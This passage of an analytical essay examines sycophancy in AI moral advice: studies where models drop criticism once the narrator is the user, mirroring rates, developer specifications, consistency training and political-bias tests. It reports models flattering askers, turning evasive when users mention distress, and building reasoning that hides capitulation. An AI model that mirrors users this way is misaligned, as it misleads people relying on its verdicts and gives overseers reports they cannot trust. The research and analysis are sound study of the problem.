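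Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, as if someone were asking about a stranger. Among the models whose results they reported, GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35% of quarrels instead of 40%, and the larger Llama model hardly changed. The rewritten posts still gave only one party's account. The common advice to present a problem as a friend's is therefore unlikely to help much unless the asker also adds what the other person would say.

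### Criticism that the asker never hears

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven models judged 200 posts from the same forum when each post was presented as a narrator's story and as the user's own. The researchers first asked each model to comment on the actions of "the narrator", using five wordings, and took the majority verdict as its independent judgement. They then sent the model the same post as an ordinary user message, with no instructions, and had GPT-4.1 classify whether the reply implied that the user had done wrong.

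Models often dropped their criticism of a post's narrator when the narrator was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27.7% of the posts whose narrators it had criticised, GPT-5 in 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. In one example, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had treated people badly at college, didn't disclose the connection and pushed the other jurors to convict. The model called this highly unethical when judging the narrator, but when replying to the juror as the user, it said the encounter must have been surprising and suggested that disclosing the connection might have been better.

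Changes in the opposite direction were rare. Llama criticised the user in 4.0% of the cases where it had cleared the narrator, and GPT-5 in 3.5%. Claude never did, but it had cleared only 12 of the 200 narrators, so it had few opportunities to.

These figures are closer to a mirroring rate than the other studies' figures are. If the writers mostly believed they had behaved acceptably, the criticisms were cases where the model's judgement conflicted with the asker's view, and the share that disappeared shows how often the model gave way. For a model whose independent judgement is right 80% of the time, a mirroring rate between 28% and 46%, taken at face value, would reduce the likelihood ratio for agreement from 4 to between 2.0 and 1.6.

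That estimate is probably too high. Li and colleagues asked the models to evaluate the narrator but did not ask them to evaluate the user, and asking for an evaluation may invite fault-finding. When judging independently, Claude condemned 94% of the narrators, which seems harsh. It would be fairer to ask the same explicit question in both conditions. Also, in some cases where the criticism disappeared, the models gave no verdict instead of approving. An asker who gets no verdict has less reason to feel reassured than one who is told she was right, though she may not notice the difference.

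The researchers then told the models how the user had been feeling. Mentioning loneliness raised the share of missing criticisms by a further 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3, and even joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Claude changed little when the information came as a background note, but its share rose by 16 points when users themselves said they were distressed. Someone deciding about a parent's care is quite likely to mention being exhausted or sad, perhaps only to explain her situation, and may get a less candid verdict as a result.

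On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models rarely switched from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it. More often they switched to finding some merit in it or taking no position, and mentioning a bad mood made them more likely to take no position. A test that counts only reversals from no to yes would miss most of these shifts, so the procedure above records unclear verdicts separately.

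### Whether askers notice

An asker who recognised mirroring could discount it, but it is hard to recognise from a single conversation. Cheng and colleagues point out that people may think a reply is neutral when it isn't. Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing belief, makes it even harder to notice when an answer is too agreeable. The replies that Li and colleagues classed as evasive are especially hard to recognise, because avoiding the question can look balanced and thoughtful.

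Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal audience dependence. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 short explanations in which a model gave up a right answer under pressure. About a third of the explanations for factual questions reached the right answer and then gave the wrong one, which a careful reader could catch. Only 16% of those for moral questions did this. In 82%, the opinion had become part of the argument, so the explanation appeared to support the verdict. The doubts about the benchmark's moral answers also apply here, but the difference suggests that moral explanations are less likely to contradict themselves. Bhalla and Gligorić cite two other 2026 papers, by Blandfort and colleagues and by Rabby and colleagues, as evidence that sycophantic replies can change people's moral decisions even when the model's reasoning is presented as neutral.

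Mirroring does not seem to reduce users' trust in a model. In Myra Cheng's experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, participants trusted the agreeing model more than the one that did not flatter them. The paper covered 11 models and 2,405 participants. An asker's trust in an assistant can't replace a test, because mirroring helps produce that trust.

An asker can run paired queries of her own, but one result is weak evidence. An assistant that mirrors 28% of the time will still give matching verdicts on a single pair 72% of the time. If she runs about ten pairs, each on a different question, and the verdicts match in every pair, she can reasonably conclude that the assistant mirrors less often than that, because an assistant with a 28% mirroring rate would produce ten matches only about 4% of the time.

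## Whether a fixed specification restores the verdict's value

An asker who runs paired queries and finds mirroring can only give the model's verdicts less weight. The developer can try to stop the mirroring by writing a specification of how the model should judge and training it to judge that way for everyone. If this worked completely, the sister and the brother would get the same verdict on the same facts. The mirroring rate would be zero, and if the model's independent judgement was right 80% of the time, its agreement would have the full likelihood ratio of 4.

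There is a good case for this reply. The developer writes the specification before the sister asks anything, so her opinion can't have shaped it. She can read it to see what standard the assistant is supposed to apply, which she can't do with most people she might ask. The specification also gives the developer something to reward other than approval. That should weaken the incentive that produces Prendergast's yes-men, although raters' opinions could still affect whether they think an answer meets the standard.

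### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI released the first version of its specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the current version, which was released on 29 October 2026 and reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

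The rule closest to the siblings' problem is about objectivity. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular viewpoint, but according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model must not infer such a wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blogger's comparison of the new version with the old, reproduces an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. In the good reply, the model reports what supporters and critics think. In the bad reply, it complains that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs. The example concerns news, but the same rule would stop an assistant from telling the sister that safety comes first just because she seems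 to think so.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) ranks such rules by how firmly they hold. Nobody can override the small set of hard rules. Hints in the conversation can change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can change its truthfulness or objectivity. So "I think we ought to move her" doesn't give the model permission to agree. "Make the best case for moving her" does, but then the sister knows she is reading a case she asked for. Mowshowitz found this ranking essentially unchanged in October.

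The model may also use information it has about the user. Infobae reports an example in which someone comparing job offers has mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model can apply that priority if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. Wanting predictable hours is a preference about the user's own life. The sister's belief that safety outweighs her mother's wishes is a moral opinion about someone else, though it might look like a similar preference in the assistant's memory. Applying it silently would mirror her view, but if the assistant wrote "given that you put safety first", she could see that the answer was conditional on that view.

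OpenAI is reluctant to have the model judge contested moral questions. It points out that models often work in areas where people don't agree on one morally correct answer, and that if models chose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions very broadly. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. The October version lets the model mention consequences that a user may have overlooked, such as regretting an angry email, but it doesn't let the model treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

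These rules allow some verdicts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reprints an example from the February 2025 version in which a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply begins "Absolutely!" and adds that how to celebrate is a personal matter.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution, as a written set of principles that guide the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules about actions with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. An asker can check a reply against a rule that the model must not infer which viewpoint she wants. She will find it harder to tell whether a reply shows good character, so she has to trust the model's judgement more under an approach based on character.

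None of the OpenAI rules described here settles whether an 84-year-old with early dementia should move. They cover how the model should answer, so its verdict has to come from whatever moral judgement it acquired from its training text and from the people who rated its answers. A specification that gave verdicts on such questions would have to be much more detailed.

### From the document to the model

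A developer has to train a model to follow a specification. OpenAI describes people, not the model, as the primary audience of its Model Spec. In one common training method, people or another model grade sample replies against the written rules, and training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers.

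OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still fall short of the Spec. The text is often up to three months ahead of the models. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, it might learn to avoid siding with users who state their opinion, but still side with a user who reveals hers by telling the story from her own point of view.

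*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an OpenAI update of April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec ruled this out. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The specification is therefore evidence of what the developer is aiming for, and the sister would still need paired queries to find out what her assistant actually does.

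OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI says its models have improved on these tests over time, and attributes only a small part of the improvement to grading older models against newer rules. But a test that grades replies one at a time can miss audience dependence, because the replies to the sister and the brother could each look reasonable until someone compares them.

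### Training for the same answer

Consistency training aims at audience dependence directly. In outline, it has three steps.

1. Give the model a case in which nobody states an opinion, and save its answer.
2. Make two copies of the case, adding "I think it would be right" to one and "I think it would be wrong" to the other.
3. Adjust the model until its answers to both copies match the saved answer.

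A developer can use this method even on questions that divide its own staff, because nobody has to decide which verdict is correct. For the same reason, the method can't correct a mistaken verdict. If the saved answer is wrong, the model learns to give it to everyone.

The saved answer has to stay fixed, because if the developer rewarded only agreement between the copies, the model could earn the full reward by giving every case the same verdict. The training also needs cases in which the user adds a fact that ought to change the answer. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore whatever users add, which might look like Claude's weak response to new constraints. One added sentence won't cover all the ways real askers reveal their views, since they also do so through their mood, their part in the story and their choice of details.

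How much the asker gains depends on how good the model's independent judgement is. Suppose an assistant mirrors the asker's view 28% of the time, which is the lowest rate in Li and colleagues' test, taken at face value. Suppose also that consistency training removes all the mirroring. The sister starts 60% confident that the move is right, and the assistant agrees with her.

| Accuracy of independent judgement | Ratio for agreement, before training | Ratio for agreement, after training | Her confidence, before training | Her confidence, after training |
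|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 65% | 69% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 4 | 75% | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 9 | 80% | 93% |

An assistant that is right half the time gains nothing from the training. Agreement from a perfectly consistent assistant that is right 60% of the time is also weaker evidence than agreement from one that is right 80% of the time but still sometimes mirrors the asker's views. An asker choosing between these two would do better with the second.

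### A judge that always gives the same verdict

Suppose a developer who is worried about the mistreatment of old people specifies that moving a parent against her wishes is always wrong. The assistant says so to the sister, the brother and everyone else, so it passes every paired query that varies only the asker's opinion. But like an assistant that mirrors the asker's views, it gives verdicts that don't depend on whether the move is right. It says "wrong" in 100% of cases, both when the move is wrong and when it is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

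The argument against audience dependence supports only giving every asker the same verdicts. A specification can achieve that, but a verdict of "wrong" is evidence that an act is wrong only if the assistant gives it to a larger share of wrong acts than of right ones.

A constant judge disagrees with one side of any divided family, so it can mislead people in a way that a mirror, which never disagrees with anyone, can't. If the sister assumed its "wrong" came from a judge that is right 80% of the time, her confidence would fall from 60% to 27% for no good reason. The version of the paired test that changes a relevant fact, such as the number of falls, would help expose such a judge.

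Few assistants are likely to be as rigid as this, but many could be too strict or too lenient. Suppose one calls 95% of wrong acts wrong, but also 60% of right acts. Its "wrong" has a ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. Its "right" has a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, because it rarely approves of a wrong act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condemned 94% of the forum narrators in Li and colleagues' test. If many of them had behaved acceptably, its criticism was weak evidence against them, while its rare approvals may have been worth more. An asker therefore needs to know how often an assistant gives each verdict to judge how much weight either deserves.

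### Whose judgement the verdict carries

If a specification did contain detailed moral rules, the accuracy of a verdict would depend on the rules and on how well the model applied them. Suppose the rules give the right verdict in a share p of cases, and the model applies them correctly in a share r. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the model is right in

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

of all cases. The second part covers the times when a misapplied bad rule happens to produce the right verdict. With rules that are right 85% of the time and a model that applies them correctly 90% of the time, the verdict is right 78% of the time and has a ratio of about 3.5. With rules that are right 70% of the time, accuracy falls to 66% and the ratio to 1.9. If the rules are right only half the time, the ratio is 1 however faithfully the model follows them.

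The sister would then be relying on the authors' moral judgement, and would have the usual trouble identifying moral experts. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from many departments approve the final version. This process may well prevent careless drafting, but it doesn't show how often the authors would be right about care homes, and the company doesn't claim that they are authorities on such questions.

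Where the rules are silent, as OpenAI's mostly are on family decisions, the model's learned judgement takes the place of p.

### Whether a model's own judgement tracks anything

Researchers disagree about how good that learned judgement is. Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that a model can perform well on moral tests without being morally competent. In Zhu and Lazar's summary of the argument (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026), current evaluations show at most moral performance and don't establish the competence that would justify deeper confidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a system visibly does from the capacities people infer from it.

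A verdict can be evidence even if the model has no moral understanding. A photocopy of a doctor's notes is as informative as the original, although the copier knows no medicine. Similarly, a model that reliably reproduced the verdicts of good judges would be worth consulting. Imitation differs from competence when a case is unlike anything in the training text, because an imitator then has no good verdict to copy. It also matters whom the model imitates. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws an analogy with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

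Kilov and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on separate parts of moral reasoning:

- picking out the morally relevant features of a case;
- weighing them;
- explaining why they matter;
- reaching a conclusion;
- noticing what information is missing.

The first experiment used 12 short cases from earlier studies. The researchers took the best answer to each case from a group of ordinary people, and 590 raters compared pairs of answers without expert guidance. Four of the six models beat the human answers at picking out relevant features. Only GPT-4o beat them at explaining why the features mattered, and only Llama 3.3 at reaching a conclusion. No model did significantly worse than people on any part. The leads were modest. For example, raters would prefer GPT-4o's choice of features to the human one an estimated 58% of the time.

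The published cases contained few irrelevant details, and they may have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. These cases are closer to the siblings' situation, since the sister may write three paragraphs about the house, the neighbours and last Christmas, and mention only in passing that her mother understood the risk and chose to stay. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

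Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic, although Lazar also worked on the earlier study. They reanalysed MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models had scored poorly when an automated judge checked their ordinary answers against these lists. Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair, because a sensible answer doesn't include every relevant point, so they asked the models to write lists too. On 100 of the dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists, compared with 68% to 72% for their ordinary answers. On another 100, chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to have the most points that the models' lists lacked, 11 models' lists still contained more than twice as many unshared points as the philosophers' lists.

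They also found that about 44% of the philosophers' criteria in the answer key broke the benchmark's own requirement to be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

These results are good evidence that models can name the considerations on both sides of a question, but weaker evidence about their verdicts. Small, older models did almost as well as the leading ones at writing lists. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are remarkably competent or listing considerations is fairly easy. A long list will also match more of the philosophers' points than a short one. An assistant could list the falls, the dementia and the mother's wishes and still give one of them far too much weight. Zhu and Lazar say their results only partly support the claim that models can recommend the right action.

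Other findings suggest that irrelevant factors also affect models' moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues cite an older study by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. A specification that dealt only with the asker's opinion would leave both faults in place.

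None of this research measures how often a model's moral verdicts are true, which would require an agreed list of true verdicts. The 80% figure in the examples is therefore an assumption. An asker can reasonably believe that a leading model does better than a coin toss on questions like hers, given how many relevant considerations it can identify, but she should be much less sure that it does better than she does.

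### The same mistake for everyone

When everyone uses the same judge, its mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 families face the same kind of decision. If each asks a different doctor, and the doctors are right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, about 200 families will get bad advice. If they all ask one assistant that applies one rule to this kind of case, and the rule has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice. Each family's odds are the same either way, but in the second case a family that got bad advice can't find out by talking to the others.

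A fixed specification also makes second opinions less valuable. If the sister's aunt asks the same assistant the same question and passes on its answer, the sister hasn't gained an independent opinion. A consistent assistant may also end the siblings' argument by persuading both of them of the same mistake, whereas one that mirrors its users at least leaves them arguing, which might bring out something they had missed.

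Having one source of verdicts does make mistakes easier to fix. A developer that learns of a bad rule can change it once for every user, which is easier than retraining 1,000 doctors. But people first have to notice the mistake, and a rule that gives safety slightly too much weight is harder to spot than one that produces absurd verdicts.

A specification can also change over time, even if it is the same for every user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August that clarified, among other things, how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. The five-value version followed ten weeks later. If the sister asks again after an update and gets a different verdict, the reason may be a revised rule rather than anything about her mother.

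### One company's values

Critics object that a single specification imposes one group's values on everyone. Families and cultures differ over how much an ageing parent's wishes should count against her safety, and a rule written by a company's staff would settle the matter for all of them. OpenAI accepts the general worry. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people surveyed around the world largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, and that OpenAI changed some of the text where they disagreed. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Spec is certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral, citing its rules on extremism, hateful content and self-harm.

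The objection is serious as a complaint about power, because one company's choices could shape the opinions of a very large number of people. It is weaker as a complaint about evidence. Every judge has values, including the family doctor, and a judge with definite values can still be right more often than the asker. Its verdicts' value as evidence depends on whether those values are good, which the survey can't establish because people may agree with a mistaken rule. Mirroring would give askers back their own values instead of the company's, which doesn't help someone who asked because she was unsure.

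Defenders reply that people can at least read a published standard and argue with it. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and that it has made many changes in response to feedback. Outsiders do argue with the text. Mowshowitz reviewed the October revision and objected, among other things, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases.

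That criticism also shows the limits of what the sister can learn by inspection. She could read the whole Spec and still not know how much weight the assistant gives to a fall or to a wish, because training fixed those weights and OpenAI hasn't written them down. A more detailed specification would let her see and dispute them, but it would also impose more of its authors' values on everyone who didn't read it. Leaving the weights unwritten doesn't reduce that imposition, since the model will still apply some weights, and they will be harder to criticise.

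### When the rule is to give no verdict

A developer can avoid the objection by specifying that the model gives no verdict on contested moral questions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes OpenAI's emphasis on human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and this emphasis tends toward such a rule. Under the rule, the sister and the brother would get the same reply, and a paired query would show no mirroring. But neither would have a verdict to use as evidence, so the rule would remove an unreliable verdict without restoring its value.

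If the model still gave verdicts on questions that nearly everyone agrees about, those verdicts would be reliable but of little use. If someone is already 99% sure that an act is wrong, agreement with a likelihood ratio of 4 only raises her confidence to about 99.7%. She would ask about the cases that divide people, and the model would decline to answer those.

A rule about when to stay silent also has to apply whatever the asker thinks. Suppose an assistant that is right 80% of the time tells the sister when it agrees with her and otherwise says only that the question is personal. It would stay silent in 20% of the cases where she is right and 80% of the cases where she is wrong, so silence would be four times as likely when she is wrong. If she knew this, her confidence should fall from 60% to 27%, just as if the assistant had told her she was wrong. If she took the silence for neutrality,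 as most people probably would, she would stay at 60% and go ahead with the move.

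## Whether consistency across users as a whole restores the verdict's value

A defender of AI moral advice could concede that individual answers shift towards the asker's views, but reply that the model is still consistent across its users as a whole. This might mean that it treats people on opposite sides equally well, that its verdicts have a stable average, or that anyone who asks from both sides can find out what the model would have concluded without knowing the asker's view. These claims need separate treatment because an assistant that only repeats its users' opinions can satisfy some of them.

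### Equal treatment of both sides

Developers test equal treatment mainly on politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. Testers give the model two requests on the same disputed topic, one from each side, such as requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A second model then compares the replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. Separate scores measure how often the replies acknowledge the opposing view and how often the model refuses. The set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays and funny stories to questions about what the model itself would support.

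Suppose an assistant that always repeats the asker's view took a version of this test about care homes. It would earn a perfect score for even-handedness by giving the sister three careful paragraphs in favour of the move and the brother three equally careful paragraphs against it. The score would show that the siblings were served equally well, which matters for fairness, but the verdicts would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.

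A good judge might even score lower. If the case for letting her stay is much stronger, such a judge would tell the brother he is right and the sister she is wrong, and could offer him better evidence. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, a model can please them equally only by giving them opposite verdicts or no verdict, so its verdict can be evidence only if it disappoints one of them.

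Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions and to describe several views where people have reached no moral consensus. It doesn't present even-handedness as proof that Claude's opinions are correct. Many of the paired requests ask for one-sided writing, and a model that argues whichever side the user requests is responding correctly. The opinion questions come closest to asking for a moral verdict, but the overall score averages them with the other requests.

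A model that always agreed with the asker would do badly on a different test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model marks replies down for five faults, including amplifying the user's political stance and covering only one side. An assistant that told each sibling they were right would commit both of these. But presenting political opinions as the model's own is also a fault, so a model that gave both siblings the same definite verdict could lose marks too, and the safest way to score well is to give no verdict.

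### What the developers' tests found

In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal.

More recent Claude models score slightly higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without standing instructions. The improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user, so it is weak evidence about verdicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026.

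The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3 on OpenAI's test. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias, but that is partly because users seldom ask politically slanted questions.

In both tests, the developer's own model did the main grading. Campbell Brown, whose company Forum AI runs its own tests of chatbots, complains in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* that developers are "grading their own homework". Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what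 the user had asked. Forum AI also grades with its own AI model, built with advice from experts, so outside tests still need their graders checked.

A model can treat both sides' requests equally and still lean one way when asked a political question directly. In a *Washington Post* test covered by The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), the newspaper asked for 30-word answers, which left little room for a second side. It had also switched off personalisation, so the leanings probably came from the models themselves and not from stored information about a user. If so, they affect whether the models' answers are accurate, not whether the answers change with the asker.

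### A stable average

Suppose an assistant approves of the move for 60% of the people who ask about putting a parent in a care home, and this figure hardly changes from month to month. Someone might take its steadiness as a sign of a settled judgement. To see why it isn't, let f be the share of askers who favour the action and q the share of actions the assistant would approve of independently. With a mirroring rate of s, its overall approval rate is

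sf + (1 − s)q.

For an assistant that always mirrors, s is 1 and the approval rate is f. The rate then stays at 60% because the share of askers in favour does. A developer could learn more from a period when opinions changed. If the share of askers in favour rose from 60% to 70% while the cases stayed much the same, the approval rate would rise by 10 points for an assistant that always mirrors, by 5 points for one that mirrors half the time, and not at all for one that never mirrors.

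Even when the consistency comes from the model, it doesn't show that the model is right. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study in which researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. They named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. If each race has one better candidate, at most one of the models is right when they disagree. Even if they agreed in 10 of every 100 races and were right each time, they could give at most 110 right answers out of 200, so their average accuracy can't be above 55%. The researchers used the developers' programming interfaces and forbade hedging. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend anyone when given the same direct question.

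### When a poll of users is worth consulting

A poll can be very good evidence. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter is more likely than not to be right and makes mistakes independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

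Suppose 101 askers are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

(number of ways to choose k askers from 101) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k).

The total is about 84%. On average about 56 askers will be right, typically give or take about 5, so the number is usually at least 51. With three such askers, the majority would be right only 57% of the time, and with 1,001 it would be right about 99.9% of the time.

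An assistant that always mirrors could, in principle, collect better evidence than most human advisers have. If the majority of users is right 84% of the time, whether the move is right or wrong, the majority's opinion has a likelihood ratio of about 5. It would raise the sister's confidence from 60% to 89%, compared with 86% for a doctor who is right 80% of the time. But the theorem also works in reverse, so if each asker is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right 16% of the time. On moral questions, there is no agreed way to check whether users are right more than half the time.

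Shared culture breaks the condition that askers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose their common upbringing favors the right answer on 60% of moral questions, where each asker has a 65% chance of being right, and the wrong answer on the other 40%, where each has a 40% chance. Each asker is still right 55% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 askers is now right only about 61% of the time. Adding more askers doesn't help, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on the questions where their upbringing misleads them. The sister's confidence would rise from 60% to about 70% instead of 89%.

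Goldman gives a scientific example of the same problem. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists' opinions depend more heavily on those of their leaders. Majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, and asking more people who had grown up with it would not have exposed the mistake.

The people who ask are also not a random sample. Suppose a move is wrong in a certain kind of case and 55% of the families facing it realise this. Families who want the move have something to arrange, so they may be twice as likely to consult an assistant as families who would leave things as they are. For every 55 askers against the move, 90 would then be in favour, so 62% of askers would favour a move that is wrong. If the move were right and 55% of families realised it, 71% of askers would favour it.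 Most askers favour the move in both cases, so knowing which side has the majority is no evidence of whether the move is right. The size of the majority would still be evidence to someone who knew how skewed the sample was, but a developer has no record of the people who never asked.

Condorcet's voters also all answer the same question, whereas each family asks about a different parent. An average over a thousand questions about care homes might show what users think about a typical case, but it can't settle whether the siblings' mother should move.

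If a poll overcame all these difficulties, its authority would come from the users, and the assistant would only have counted their views. A survey with a proper sample and a neutral description of the case would do this better. It would also show the sister how people were divided, whereas her own conversation contains only her own vote.

### Asking from both sides

The claim that someone can recover the model's own judgement is more promising. Suppose someone runs a paired query about the move, and the assistant mirrors the asker's view at rate s and has a fixed independent judgement with accuracy a.

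As in the paired test, the two verdicts differ only if the assistant mirrors the asker who disagrees with its independent judgement. This happens with probability s, and each verdict then agrees with its asker. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, both verdicts give the assistant's independent judgement.

If the move is right, the probability of two verdicts in favour is (1 − s)a. If the move is wrong, it is (1 − s)(1 − a). The factor (1 − s) cancels, which leaves a likelihood ratio of

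a ÷ (1 − a).

This is the full ratio of an assistant that never mirrors. The probability that each verdict agrees with its asker is s whether the move is right or wrong, so this result has a ratio of s ÷ s, or 1.

Suppose s is 0.5 and a is 0.8, and the sister is 60% confident that the move is right. Half of all pairs will match, with a ratio of 4. In 100 cases like hers, the results would be as follows.

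| Result of the two queries | Cases | Cases in which the move is right | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts favour the move | 28 | 24 | 86% |
| Both verdicts oppose the move | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Each verdict agrees with its asker | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If she had asked only once, giving her real view, the assistant would have agreed with her in 78 of the 100 cases and raised her confidence to 69%. The second query separates those 78 cases into 28 in which the agreement is good evidence and 50 in which it is worthless. This matters if she would take a drastic step, such as selling the house, only when she was at least 80% sure. A single query could never make her that confident, but a pair would in 28 cases, and she would be right in 24 of them.

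The second query adds nothing if the assistant disagreed with her the first time, because the disagreement already reveals its independent judgement and an asker with the opposite view would get the same verdict. So she can ask first in her own voice and pose as an opponent only if the assistant agrees with her. For the same reason, asking twice doesn't help her if agreement would never change what she does. She gets a warning against the move in the same 22 cases whether she asks once or twice.

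A higher mirroring rate makes matches rarer but no weaker as evidence. If the assistant mirrors nine times in ten, only one pair in ten will match, but a match still has a ratio of 4. A match is worth as much as a disagreement because it always includes a disagreement with one of the two askers. It also has the same weaknesses, so it is worth less if the assistant is more likely to mirror false views than true ones.

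### Who can use the pair

An auditor who runs 1,000 cases through an assistant with a mirroring rate of 0.5 gets its independent verdict on about 500 of them, along with an estimate of the rate. The auditor can then check those 500 verdicts for other faults. If 95% of them condemn the action, for example, the assistant may be close to a judge that always gives the same verdict. The 500 cases may not be typical, since a model could give independent verdicts on easy cases and mirror mostly on hard ones. Pairing also can't show how accurate the independent verdicts are.

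The siblings already have a pair of answers, because they asked about the same facts from opposite sides. If they compared these answers, they would see that the assistant had agreed with each of them. Both should then return to the confidence they had before asking, provided they know that the same assistant gave both answers and that they described the case in similar ways.

None of this helps someone who sees only one answer. The sister could have run a second query, but since she didn't, the answer she has is no stronger as evidence. At a mirroring rate of 0.5, agreement in her single conversation has a ratio of 1.5, even if an auditor has recovered the assistant's independent verdict on an identical case. The auditor could help her by publishing that verdict, or by publishing the mirroring rate so that she could at least discount the agreement correctly.

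A developer could also run both versions of each question in the background and show the user a verdict only when the two answers match. With s at 0.5, users would get a verdict half the time, and it would have the full ratio of 4. A withheld verdict would not count against the user's view, because the answers differ equally often whether that view is true or false.

### When the model can still tell what the asker thinks

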